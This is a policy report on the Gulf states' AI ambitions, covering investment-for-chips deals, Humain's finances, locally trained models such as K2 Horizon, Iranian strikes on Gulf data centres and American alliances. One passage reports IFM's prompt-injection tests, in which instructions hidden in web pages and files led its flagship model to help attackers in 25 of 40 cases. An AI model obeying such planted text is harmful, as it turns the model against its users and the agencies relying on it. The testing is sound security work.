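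The case for calling Gulf investment a price paid for chips rests on what the Gulf states have received. The UAE says it is ahead of schedule on its pledge, yet G42's approval to buy chips freely still expires in April 2027. Washington did not cite investment among its reasons for upgrading the UAE's export status in July 2026, and Saudi Arabia has pledged nearly $1 trillion without receiving the same status. Money seems to have helped both states get a first batch of chips, but there is much less evidence that it improved the terms. Neither state has publicly tested its leverage by withholding money.

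In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare AI products sold as "sovereign" with the concessions that once gave American and British oil companies control over Middle Eastern land. They worry that the companies selling these products will define sovereignty to suit themselves. As they acknowledge, the analogy is imperfect, because the oil companies were buying a resource and the AI companies are selling one. This makes the Gulf's position weaker, since a ruler could eventually take over an oil company, while a customer can only stop paying and lose the service.

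### The World Liberty purchase

The most contested Emirati investment is in a cryptocurrency company rather than an AI company. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial for about half a billion dollars four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Trump and his sons had launched World Liberty in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons.

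Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, which relies largely on press investigations, says Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined the board of World Liberty, a small cryptocurrency company. This gave Sheikh Tahnoon's circle board seats of a kind that MGX, despite its billions, cannot secure by vote at Anthropic.

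In May 2025, World Liberty announced a second deal, in which MGX would use World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold its value at one dollar, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of a stablecoin can earn interest on the dollars behind it. The report cites a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% yield would produce $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million.

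The Democrats list ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the chip approvals, a $1.4 billion arms sale, the pardon of Binance's founder and MGX's acquisition of 15% of TikTok's American business. They write that these "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Their case depends heavily on timing, and some of the decisions support it poorly. Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule lifted limits on many countries besides the UAE. Humain was cleared for as many chips as G42 on the same day, although the report describes no Saudi investment in World Liberty.

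The administration rejects the allegation. In February 2026, Helberg repeated to Congress that Washington wants to export AI chips and said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties to China. The UAE might therefore have got chips without the purchase, but his answer does not settle whether the purchase affected the timing or terms. No investigation has found wrongdoing by anyone involved.

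Even if the purchase had no influence on policy, it has given opponents in Congress a reason to reopen the approvals.

### Whether the money is enough

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in its November 2026 filing. That is almost as much as everything PIF owns, including its Aramco shares. The commitments run for many years, so annual spending is a fairer comparison. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. MGX's planned $10 billion a year would cover a seventh of that, and its $49 billion fund would cover about eight months.

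A Gulf laboratory could train a good model without spending as much as Anthropic, but to keep pace with Anthropic year after year, its spending would have to come much closer. It would also lack Anthropic's customers, who brought in nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Until it found its own customers, the state would have to cover its losses.

Humain has a smaller budget and a larger plan. In September it was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, and by November, according to the announcement that Abdel Azim reports, the target was 3 gigawatts. At $30 billion a gigawatt, that would cost $90 billion. The new money it has found is modest by comparison:

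- Aramco's purchase of its stake brings in $2.6 billion in cash.
- A planned fund would raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for 250 megawatts of data centres, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات*.
- Infra, a state-backed Saudi infrastructure fund, signed financing deals worth $667 million in November, as reported in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

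These add up to about $5.8 billion, or 6% of the cost. Humain could borrow much of the rest, but even if lenders covered three quarters of the $90 billion, it would need $22.5 billion from its owners and other investors. Asking tenants to bring their own chips would be cheaper. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of the upfront cost, so the buildings and power systems for 3 gigawatts might cost Humain only $18 billion. But the tenants would then own the compute, leaving Saudi Arabia with less AI power than if Humain bought the chips itself.

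PIF cannot pay the whole bill. It reported a net profit of $17 billion for 2025, but Callen estimates that its portfolio returned −4.4%, largely because Saudi shares fell. The government used to expand the fund by giving it assets but has stopped doing so. PIF's debt rose by a quarter in 2025 to nearly $200 billion, or 21% of its assets, compared with 10–15% for a typical large sovereign fund. It has told its companies to rely less on state money, and Reuters reported in November that it was considering selling assets such as Humain to raise cash. Aramco's purchase mostly moved money from one part of the Saudi state to another.

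The war has tightened the Saudi government's own finances. Oil activity shrank by 14.6% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Liu's *沙特2027年预算出炉* (2026). Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026) reports that the government now expects a deficit of 245 billion riyals ($65 billion) for the year, or 4.9% of GDP. The original budget forecast 165 billion. Revenue was above the original forecast of 1.147 trillion riyals, presumably because of higher oil prices, but spending exceeded its forecast by much more.

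Riyadh plans to reduce the deficit to 190.56 billion riyals in 2027, but that assumes the economy will grow by about 10% as oil production recovers. Military spending is due to rise by 9 billion riyals ($2.4 billion), nearly as much as Aramco's cash payment to Humain. Financing costs are due to rise by 31%, according to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026). The kingdom can still borrow, since it expects public debt to be only 35.9% of GDP at the end of 2027. It could afford Humain's plan if it put AI ahead of most other projects. Spread over four years, $90 billion is about $22 billion a year, equal to a third of the 2026 deficit.

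Humain is therefore looking abroad. Amin wants to list it in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis, who advises companies on debt and capital at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that this would mean going public with most of Humain's construction spending still to come. The war also makes investors harder to attract. In October, attacks on Riyadh's airport forced the kingdom to cancel the Future Investment Initiative, its main conference for foreign investors.

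Soliman thinks Humain is seeking foreign shareholders both to help pay for its data centres and to prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. Its need for money and its need for licences both push it towards selling a stake to Americans.

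## Models built in the Gulf and the people who build them

The UAE can train a large language model from scratch. Its best model, K2 Horizon, competes with good open-weight models from China and the United States but trails the leading closed models. Much of what it learned came from text generated by American and Chinese models. Saudi Arabia has also trained models, but it hired a Chinese company for its largest Arabic one.

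Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, reason and use software, partly by fine-tuning it to imitate example answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards it for succeeding at tasks.

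### Four families of models

Falcon, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, was the first Gulf model to attract wide attention abroad. Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, was one of the largest open-weight models of its time. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. The institute has since focused on smaller models. The largest model in the 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1R, a reasoning model from January 2026, has 7 billion.

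Jais began in August 2023 as a 13-billion-parameter model for Arabic and English. G42's subsidiary Inception made it with MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, and Cerebras, a Californian chipmaker. They trained it on a supercomputer that Cerebras had built for G42 in California. Jais 2, with 70 billion parameters, followed in December 2025.

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM started at the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency. Some early versions were built on Meta's Llama 2, with added Arabic vocabulary and text. Humain inherited the project and in August 2025 launched a chatbot that runs on a 34-billion-parameter version. A year later, Humain turned to the Chinese company MiniMax for humain-m3, which is more than twelve times as large.

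K2 is now the most ambitious of the four. It comes from MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), founded in May 2025. According to Middle East AI News, the line began with an original K2 base model and continued with the 32-billion-parameter K2 Think, the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2, and the reasoning model K2 Think V2, released in January 2026. K2 Horizon followed in September.

### What "fully sovereign" means

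The first K2 Think, from September 2025, was a reasoning model its makers trained on top of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. For the second version they replaced Qwen with their own K2-V2. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the result "100% sovereign and open from pre-training through post-training" and says it uses only data curated by IFM. The launch statement from G42, Cerebras and MBZUAI (2026) likewise ties national sovereignty to a system that is open and reproducible at every stage.

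So the makers use "sovereign" to mean that they have the whole recipe for building their models and don't need anyone else's model as a base, even though the inputs came from several countries.

| Part of K2 Think V2 | What the makers used | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 80-layer transformer, 70 billion parameters | Standard design, with the same main dimensions as Meta's Llama 3 70B |
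| Parameters | Trained from scratch | IFM |
| Pre-training text | About 12 trillion tokens | Mostly public English web pages, which IFM filtered |
| Question-and-answer pairs for pre-training | Mistral-7B | France |
| Arabic text | 203 billion words | The Jais collection |
| Answers for fine-tuning | Mostly GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI, United States |
| Reinforcement learning | IFM's Guru dataset, a method called GRPO | UAE, with some questions from Nvidia; the method is from China's DeepSeek |
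| Training chips for the base model | Nvidia H200 | American design |
| Laboratories | Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley, Paris | – |

According to the technical report *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025), IFM started the model's pre-training data with 99 snapshots of the public web, removed duplicates and low-quality pages, and kept about 3.5 trillion words. It added scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and court opinions. Only about 3% of the words in the full collection are Arabic. IFM also had Mistral-7B, a small model made in France, write questions and answers about the best web pages, then attached them to the pages so that K2-V2 would train on both together.

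MBZUAI used GRPO for the last stage of K2 Think V2's training. In this method, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. MBZUAI ran about 200 rounds with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, then 50 more with answers up to twice as long. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that K2 Think V2 had a hallucination rate of 52%, down from 89% for K2-V2, and scored 53% on questions about long documents, up from 33%. MBZUAI had not yet trained the model to use software tools, which most companies now want such models to do.

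The most serious qualification to "fully sovereign" is that an OpenAI model wrote most of the answers in the fine-tuning data. IFM acknowledges the model's role in its later K2 Horizon report. MBZUAI says the data is its own, and it did choose the questions and filter the answers. OpenAI cannot withdraw the answers, so this dependence is much weaker than the dependence on chips, but IFM still relied on another laboratory's progress to produce them.

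K2 Think V2's makers also treat openness and sovereignty as nearly the same thing. Publishing the data and code is good for science and lets Emirati officials check what went into the model. But a university in Norway could reproduce it as easily as a ministry in Abu Dhabi, so publication gives the UAE no more control over AI than other countries have. Anyone who wants to train a successor also still needs the chips.

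### How IFM made K2 Horizon

K2 Horizon is a set of six models, the smallest meant for watches and phones and the largest for company servers. MBZUAI (2026) called it the largest fully open release in AI history. Its announcement credits "national institutions" with developing the models and does not use the word "sovereign".

The flagship is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it activates only some of its parameters for each token. It has 375 billion and uses about 23 billion at a time, which makes it much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests. A standard rule of thumb gives the computing power that pre-training took:

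C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters used per token, D is the number of tokens, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. The figures for N and D below come from the technical report *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026).

| Model | Parameters used per token | Pre-training tokens | Operations (× 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.0 trillion | 0.03 |
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 0.5 |
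| 7B | 6.9 billion | 21.9 trillion | 0.9 |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 |
| 36B-A4B | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 0.6 |
| 375B-A23B (flagship) | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 |

The flagship took half as much computing power to train as the 32-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and less than half as much as K2-V2, which took about 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Yet it scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to an Artificial Analysis post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The improvement must therefore have come mainly from better data, design and post-training.

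Other models generated about 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens. GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of them and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote much of the rest. IFM's researchers worried more about repetition than about errors, since a model asked for millions of programming problems tends to repeat the same few. So they gave it random combinations of a programming concept, a piece of real code, and instructions on style and difficulty, and got 259 million tasks that overlapped very little. They did not check most of the solutions, reasoning that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of useful steps.

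During training, the flagship's error rate sometimes jumped without warning, and 40 times the team had to go back past the latest saved copy of the model to an older one. Once, the team restarted from the same copy more than 40 times before going back to an older one solved the problem. Buying finished models does not give a country people who know how to handle such problems.

For post-training, IFM trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in search, office work, tool use, science and following instructions, and merged them into a single model. It then fine-tuned that model on 330 billion tokens of worked examples, written mainly by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *K2-Horizon* gives scores for each step:

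| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After merging the specialists | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 37.8 | 46.1 | 70.2 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service with tools) | 11.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.9 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 59.2 | 68.1 | 72.8 |

On the first three tests, the final fine-tuning added more than the reinforcement learning did. On Terminal-Bench, it added 24 points, compared with 8 from reinforcement learning. Chinese models account for part of the gain from fine-tuning, but IFM also contributed by designing the tasks and finding ways to get more out of its teacher models. For example, when a teacher model failed a coding task, a second model that could see the solution gave it hints. This raised the share of tasks with a successful example from 54% to 73%.

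IFM was slow to become as open as it had promised. The day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) noted in *K2 Horizon* that the training data was missing. IFM's download page for the model, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, said that the data and training code would follow. By November IFM had released 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 intermediate versions of the models and the code, which is more than all but a few AI developers publish.

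The models are less ready for unsupervised government work. IFM hid malicious instructions in web pages and files that the flagship model had to read for ordinary tasks. The model gave the attacker substantial help in 25 of 40 tests. IFM recommends that a person approve consequential actions and advises against leaving any of the six models to work unattended. This weakness matters in practice because MBZUAI is training 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents.

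### How far behind the frontier

Artificial Analysis gave K2 Horizon a score of 47 in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 two months later. The 18-point gap is only a rough comparison of the models, because the firm changes the tests in its index from one version to the next and it is not clear that both scores come from the same version.

The individual tests allow a fairer comparison. IFM compared models on the tests in the table under a single version of the index, 4.1.1. GLM-5.2 was the strongest Chinese open-weight model on most of these tests. Claude Sonnet 5 is one of Anthropic's mid-range models.

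| Test | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA, a rating) | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,584 |
| τ³-Banking | 34.0 | 34.6 | 37.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 42.7 | 50.5 | 53.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.0 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 91.1 |
| Research physics (CritPt) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 16.9 |
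| Long documents (AA-LCR) | 76.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Factual accuracy (AA-Omniscience) | 23.0 | 24.3 | 40.1 |

GLM-5.2 is ahead on all nine, though by less than a point on two, and is about twice the size of K2 Horizon. K2 Horizon beats both on a tenth measure, how often a model avoids making up an answer. It also beats GLM-5.2 on some tests outside the index, including Toolathlon, which measures how well a model uses software tools. IFM's claim to compete with leading open-weight models is therefore fair. But its main comparison leaves out Kimi K3, the newer Chinese model that was used to help train K2 Horizon. A model trained on a better model's answers usually performs worse than that model.

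K2 Horizon is probably at least ten months behind the leading models on difficult science. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam and 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, by Google's own figures. Ten months later, K2 Horizon had reached neither score. It may be only a few months behind on using software tools, where it beats one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on several tests. These are rough estimates, because test conditions differ and developers can train for particular tests.

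The gap in training compute is much larger, and has grown. By the same rule of thumb, Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵, five times as many. K2-V2, the largest of the Gulf training runs described here, took only about a third more than Falcon. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch's estimate, about a hundred times as many as K2-V2 and more than two hundred times as many as K2 Horizon's flagship. The newest American models have probably used even more.

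Gulf laboratories have kept their models reasonably good by copying others' methods, using fewer active parameters for efficiency, and learning from stronger models. These approaches work best for a laboratory that is following others. To lead, a laboratory has to try ideas nobody has published, and many of its large experiments will fail.

A shortage of chips explains only part of the compute gap. In November 2025, Washington cleared 35,000 chips for G42 that are newer and faster than H200s. Even 35,000 H200s, running at 35% of their top speed, could in theory do the pre-training for all six K2 Horizon models in about eight days. The same H200s would need well over a year for a training run the size of Grok 4's. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could do that run in a little over two months, but only if OpenAI and Oracle, which are due to operate the site, gave IFM all of that capacity.

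### The researchers

*K2-Horizon* lists just over 90 contributors, a small team for six models. DeepSeek named about 200 people for DeepSeek-V3, the model that made its reputation in late 2024. A small team suits a country of the UAE's size, which can attract 90 good researchers with high salaries and access to chips, but losing ten or twenty of them could set the work back badly.

The work is also spread across three countries. IFM opened in May 2025 around a new laboratory in Silicon Valley, and also has offices in Abu Dhabi and Paris. The contributor list does not show who works where, but one of the project's two leaders, Hector Liu, directs the Silicon Valley laboratory. The other, IFM's founder Eric Xing, is president of MBZUAI and was previously a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. At least two other contributors, Joel Hestness and Daria Soboleva, have published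 as Cerebras researchers. IFM used methods from their group to help choose the models' batch sizes and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large).

MBZUAI presents this arrangement as placing "frontier model development in the UAE" while drawing on talent from other AI centres. That is a sensible way for a small country to build a laboratory quickly. But researchers in California can join OpenAI or Anthropic without relocating, and they work under American law. In 2022 Washington barred Americans from helping China make advanced chips unless they had a licence. No such rule applies to Emirati AI, but Washington could slow IFM down by restricting who can work for it as well as its access to chips.

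By contrast, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers at China's DeepSeek had never studied or worked outside China. DeepSeek would keep most of its team even if the US government recalled every American and closed every visa route.

Abu Dhabi's long-term plan is to train AI researchers in the country, at MBZUAI. Many of them are foreigners, and a foreign graduate who stays adds as much to Emirati AI as a citizen would. But they are hard to keep, because the UAE offers skilled foreigners ten-year residence visas but rarely citizenship. A researcher with a better offer from London or Beijing therefore has fewer reasons to stay than a naturalized citizen would. The war with Iran gives foreign researchers another reason to leave. The UAE is also training 80,000 federal employees, who will help ministries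 use AI but will not replace the few dozen people who can fix a failing training run.

Saudi Arabia has a harder problem, despite its plan to train 100,000 AI specialists. Humain commissioned humain-m3 and got a large Arabic model, probably sooner than it could have built one itself. But MiniMax's engineers gained most of the experience of building it, which Humain will need for its next model.

### Whether a pole needs a frontier model

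There is a reasonable case that building models locally matters little, because a state can download a strong open-weight model and adapt it. Nobody can recall the downloaded weights, and many licences allow any use. Adapting a model also takes much less computing than training one. K2 Horizon's post-training took about two weeks of computing time. Most government work, such as answering questions about permits or summarising medical records, needs reliability and good Arabic more than world-class ability in physics.

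IFM's own tests support this argument. Kimi K3 did better than K2 Horizon on knowledge of the UAE, which should be one advantage of a national model. It correctly answered 95.2% of questions about the UAE drawn from Wikipedia, against K2 Horizon's 92.2%, and 77.9% of questions about the country's leadership, against 66.5%. K2 Horizon refused more of the harmful requests specific to the region, at 99.5% against 96%, and gave more neutral answers on the region's controversial subjects. An Emirati ministry could probably fix most of Kimi K3's shortcomings by fine-tuning it.

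The usual reply is that the companies publishing these models can stop. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell access to their best models rather than releasing them. Chinese companies publish theirs partly to win users abroad. They may stop once they have those users, or the Chinese government may tell them to. Licences can also restrict use. When IFM assembled public datasets for K2 Horizon, it removed text generated by Meta's Llama models and one version of Alibaba's Qwen, presumably because of their licence terms.

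If Gulf labs could no longer get worked examples from other countries' models, they would fall behind gradually as those models improved, as they would under a ban on chip exports. K2 Horizon gives some idea of how far. It scored 46 points on Terminal-Bench before the final fine-tuning and 70 after it. Without the worked examples from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it might have stayed closer to 46. IFM could have made up some of the difference by using older teacher models or more reinforcement learning.

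The second option needs a lot of computing power because the model has to attempt each task many times to discover what works. Open-weight models from abroad spare the UAE much of that computing, so losing access to them would make it more dependent on American chips. Losing both the models and the chips would be far worse than losing either, and a serious break between the Gulf and Washington could coincide with Chinese companies becoming less willing to share their models.

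Adapting other people's models is enough for a state that only wants to run public services without fear of being cut off, and the UAE can already do this. A pole also has to keep up when other countries have models that can find flaws in its software or speed up their own weapons research, and a year-old open model may be a poor defence against the best current closed one. A pole can manage without the best model in the world, but it must be able to keep improving its own after its suppliers stop helping. IFM has the data, the code and some of the people to do that, though more slowly. Humain could fall back on ALLaM, which is much smaller than the model it has just bought.

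## War, American protection and the rivalry between the two states

Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. Six months later, Amazon gave up on recovering some of the data stored there. A state within range of an enemy has to defend its data centres or replace what it loses, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia rely on the United States for much of both. They are also rivals and deal with Washington separately.

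### The attacks on Amazon

The war began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated against the Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March its drones hit two UAE sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone struck near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banking and payments. They also affected ride sharing and food delivery. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the strikes were possibly the first to target data centres in a war.

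AWS divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others running. Careful customers keep copies of their data in at least two. The attack disabled two of the UAE region's three zones. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that standard backup designs failed because several sites were physically damaged at the same time.

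An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If each of two zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. If there is also a 5% yearly chance of an attack, and half of all attacks disable both zones, the chance of losing both rises to about 2.5%, roughly 250 times as high.

| Date in 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
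| Early March | Drones hit two sites directly | A nearby strike damages one site |
| Late March | – | More drone attacks disrupt service |
| April | AWS still lists 37 services as disrupted and expects repairs to take several months | A second zone fails, which takes the whole region offline |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in one zone and keeps working on the other two | AWS gives up on data held only in the region and promises an update in early 2027 |

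The September entries come from Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), and the April figures for the UAE from Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). AWS said that most customers had moved elsewhere before the losses became permanent. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, so the company can absorb the damage. The damage is much worse for Bahrain, which has been without its AWS region since April.

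Saudi Arabia's oil industry recovered from a large attack much faster. In September 2019, strikes on Aramco's Abqaiq plant briefly halted nearly half of the kingdom's oil production. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* recounts that Aramco restored full output within weeks because it had spare capacity and duplicate processing lines and could replace parts quickly. A Gulf AI operator would find it hard to do the same. Few can afford to keep a billion dollars' worth of chips idle as a reserve, and replacements would come from the United States. G42 can order them freely until April 2027, but Humain would need a US licence to replace chips lost in an attack on a Saudi data centre.

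The Gulf states are still in danger. A ceasefire was in effect at the end of April, but by August the UAE was again detecting ballistic missiles from Iran (Al Bawaba, *UAE detects two ballistic missiles launched from Iran*, 2026). On 18 November Gulf governments said they had intercepted missiles and drones from Iran and its Houthi allies in Yemen (Alashray, *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*, 2026).

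### A campus that may be dispersed and partly buried

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The video included a map of the supposed site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war.

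Emirati officials had begun reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. In September, Reuters reported in The Straits Times that the 5-gigawatt project would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. The article relied on six unnamed people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. They described several possible changes:

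- building some of the data centres underground;
- putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast;
- adding drone and missile interceptors, and electronic jamming equipment;
- using blast-resistant concrete, with backup power and cooling.

The first phase would go ahead on the original site with some extra protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, but that the details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. Both accounts could be true, since the first buildings were nearly complete and the changes mostly concern later phases. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how it would affect costs and timing.

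Dispersal reduces what one attack can destroy, but it creates more places to defend. The original campus was to cover about 26 square kilometres, which is compact enough for one set of air defences to protect, while ten smaller sites might need ten sets. Burying the computers would protect the chips, which are the most expensive part, but the cooling equipment would still have to release its heat outside, and power lines and fibre-optic cables would still have to reach the site. An attacker could shut down a buried data centre by damaging this exposed equipment. The mountains are also in the part of the country nearest to Iran, so defenders there would have less warning.

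Dispersing chips across several sites hampers training models more than running them. A ministry's questions can go to whichever site is working. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, which is slower and harder to manage over long distances. Developers can train across several sites, but 5 gigawatts of scattered chips would be less useful for building a frontier model than the same chips in one place.

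Delay may cost more than concrete. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, each year of delay costs about $5.4 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a six-month delay to the remaining 4 gigawatts would cost almost $11 billion.

### American protection and its price

Gulf air defences performed well by most measures. The UAE alone intercepted thousands of missiles and drones, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia both rely mainly on American systems, Patriot and THAAD, to stop ballistic missiles, and Washington decides who gets replacement interceptors. Lockheed Martin delivered only about 600 of the most advanced Patriot interceptors to all its customers in 2025. Cheaper weapons can stop many drones, so the UAE does not need a Patriot for every attack. Even so, heavy fighting could use up a stock of interceptors within weeks, much sooner than the years it takes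 for a stock of AI chips to become obsolete.

The Gulf has better alternatives to American air defence than to American chips. Both states have bought South Korea's Cheongung-II system, which can intercept ballistic missiles. The American satellites that detect missile launches would be harder to replace.

Relying on an ally for defence, as Taiwan and much of Europe also do, does not by itself rule out being a pole. The Gulf's position is harder because it depends on the same government for both chips and protection. If Abu Dhabi defied Washington over a Chinese customer, it would have to consider that Washington might withhold interceptors as well as chips. The United States might never make that threat, since it has its own bases to protect in the UAE, but Emirati leaders would be reckless to ignore the possibility.

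The American presence also helps explain why Iran attacked. Iran said it hit cloud-computing sites because of "their role in supporting military operations". The US military used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments during the strikes on Iran, and it runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The military has not disclosed whether the attacks on Amazon affected its operations. A commercial data centre in the Gulf can serve banks, companies and an army at once, so an attack meant to stop the army will also hit civilian customers.

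A purely Emirati data centre might be a little safer, because removing Amazon and OpenAI would remove one motive for attack, but several others would remain. Abqaiq was attacked in 2019 even though it belonged to the Saudi state oil company. The UAE also supported the American campaign, which gave Iran a reason to attack Emirati sites whoever owned them. Removing the American companies would also give Washington less reason to defend the sites.

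#### Whether the war helped the UAE in Washington

A more favourable reading of the war is that the UAE showed it was a dependable ally and got easier access to chips as a result. When the Commerce Department eased export controls on the UAE in July 2026, it cited the country's support against Iran. This reading fits the middle-power view, because it means the UAE can bargain with military help as well as money.

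The war probably helped the UAE get the upgrade, but Washington was already moving in that direction. It had cleared chips for G42 in November 2025 and brought the UAE into Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative, in January 2026. Being attacked was evidently not enough to get the upgrade. Bahrain's cloud services suffered worse damage than the UAE's, but the July rule covered only the UAE. Saudi Arabia also came under attack and still needs licences.

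The war has also shown how much the chip industry depends on the Gulf. More than 70% of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which gets over 40% of its electricity from gas, much of it imported from Qatar. Qatar also supplies over a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need. This dependence gives the United States another reason to protect the region, but it gives Abu Dhabi and Riyadh little leverage, because the gas and helium belong to Qatar and are shipped through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran can threaten.

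American support for the war is also weaker than one would expect from the formal alliance. Alashray reports that the war raised energy prices and contributed to the anger that hurt President Trump's party in the November elections. A later administration might want to do less for the Gulf's defence, whatever its view of the Gulf's data centres.

### Different places in American arrangements

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Washington invited the UAE but not Saudi Arabia to the first summit, as Semafor's *Global powers target Gulf AI collaborations* (2025) reported, even though the kingdom had agreed a month earlier to set up a rare-earth refinery with the United States. Qatar and the UAE became the eighth and ninth signatories in January, according to the Hudson Institute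 (2026).

Saudi Arabia had not joined Pax Silica when the group had twelve members, according to the Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration*. The group then expanded at a second summit in June and had 25 signatories by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). It is unclear whether Saudi Arabia was among the new signatories.

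The UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 and Saudi Arabia did not, according to the list of signatories in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Al-Monitor confirms that Qatar and Israel also signed. The declaration proposes working groups on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience. If these groups go on to shape rules about sensitive technology, Emirati officials will take part in the discussions without their Saudi counterparts.

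Relations with Israel may be part of the explanation. The UAE established them in 2020, but Saudi Arabia did not. The Cairo Review's *The New Gulf Realignments* says this is because the step would be more politically damaging for the kingdom, as custodian of Islam's holiest sites. Joining a small American-led group that includes Israel is therefore easier for Abu Dhabi than for Riyadh, though Qatar joined without having formal relations with Israel.

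| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| First national AI strategy | 2017 | 2020 |
| National champion | G42, founded 2018 | Humain, founded 2025 |
| Chinese technology | G42 cut ties with Huawei | Huawei remains in the 5G network; Humain commissioned a model from MiniMax |
| Advanced chips | Listed recipients need no licence, G42 until April 2027 | Every buyer needs a licence |
| Pax Silica | Signed January 2026 | Outside in early 2026, unclear since |
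| San Francisco Declaration | Signed | Did not sign |

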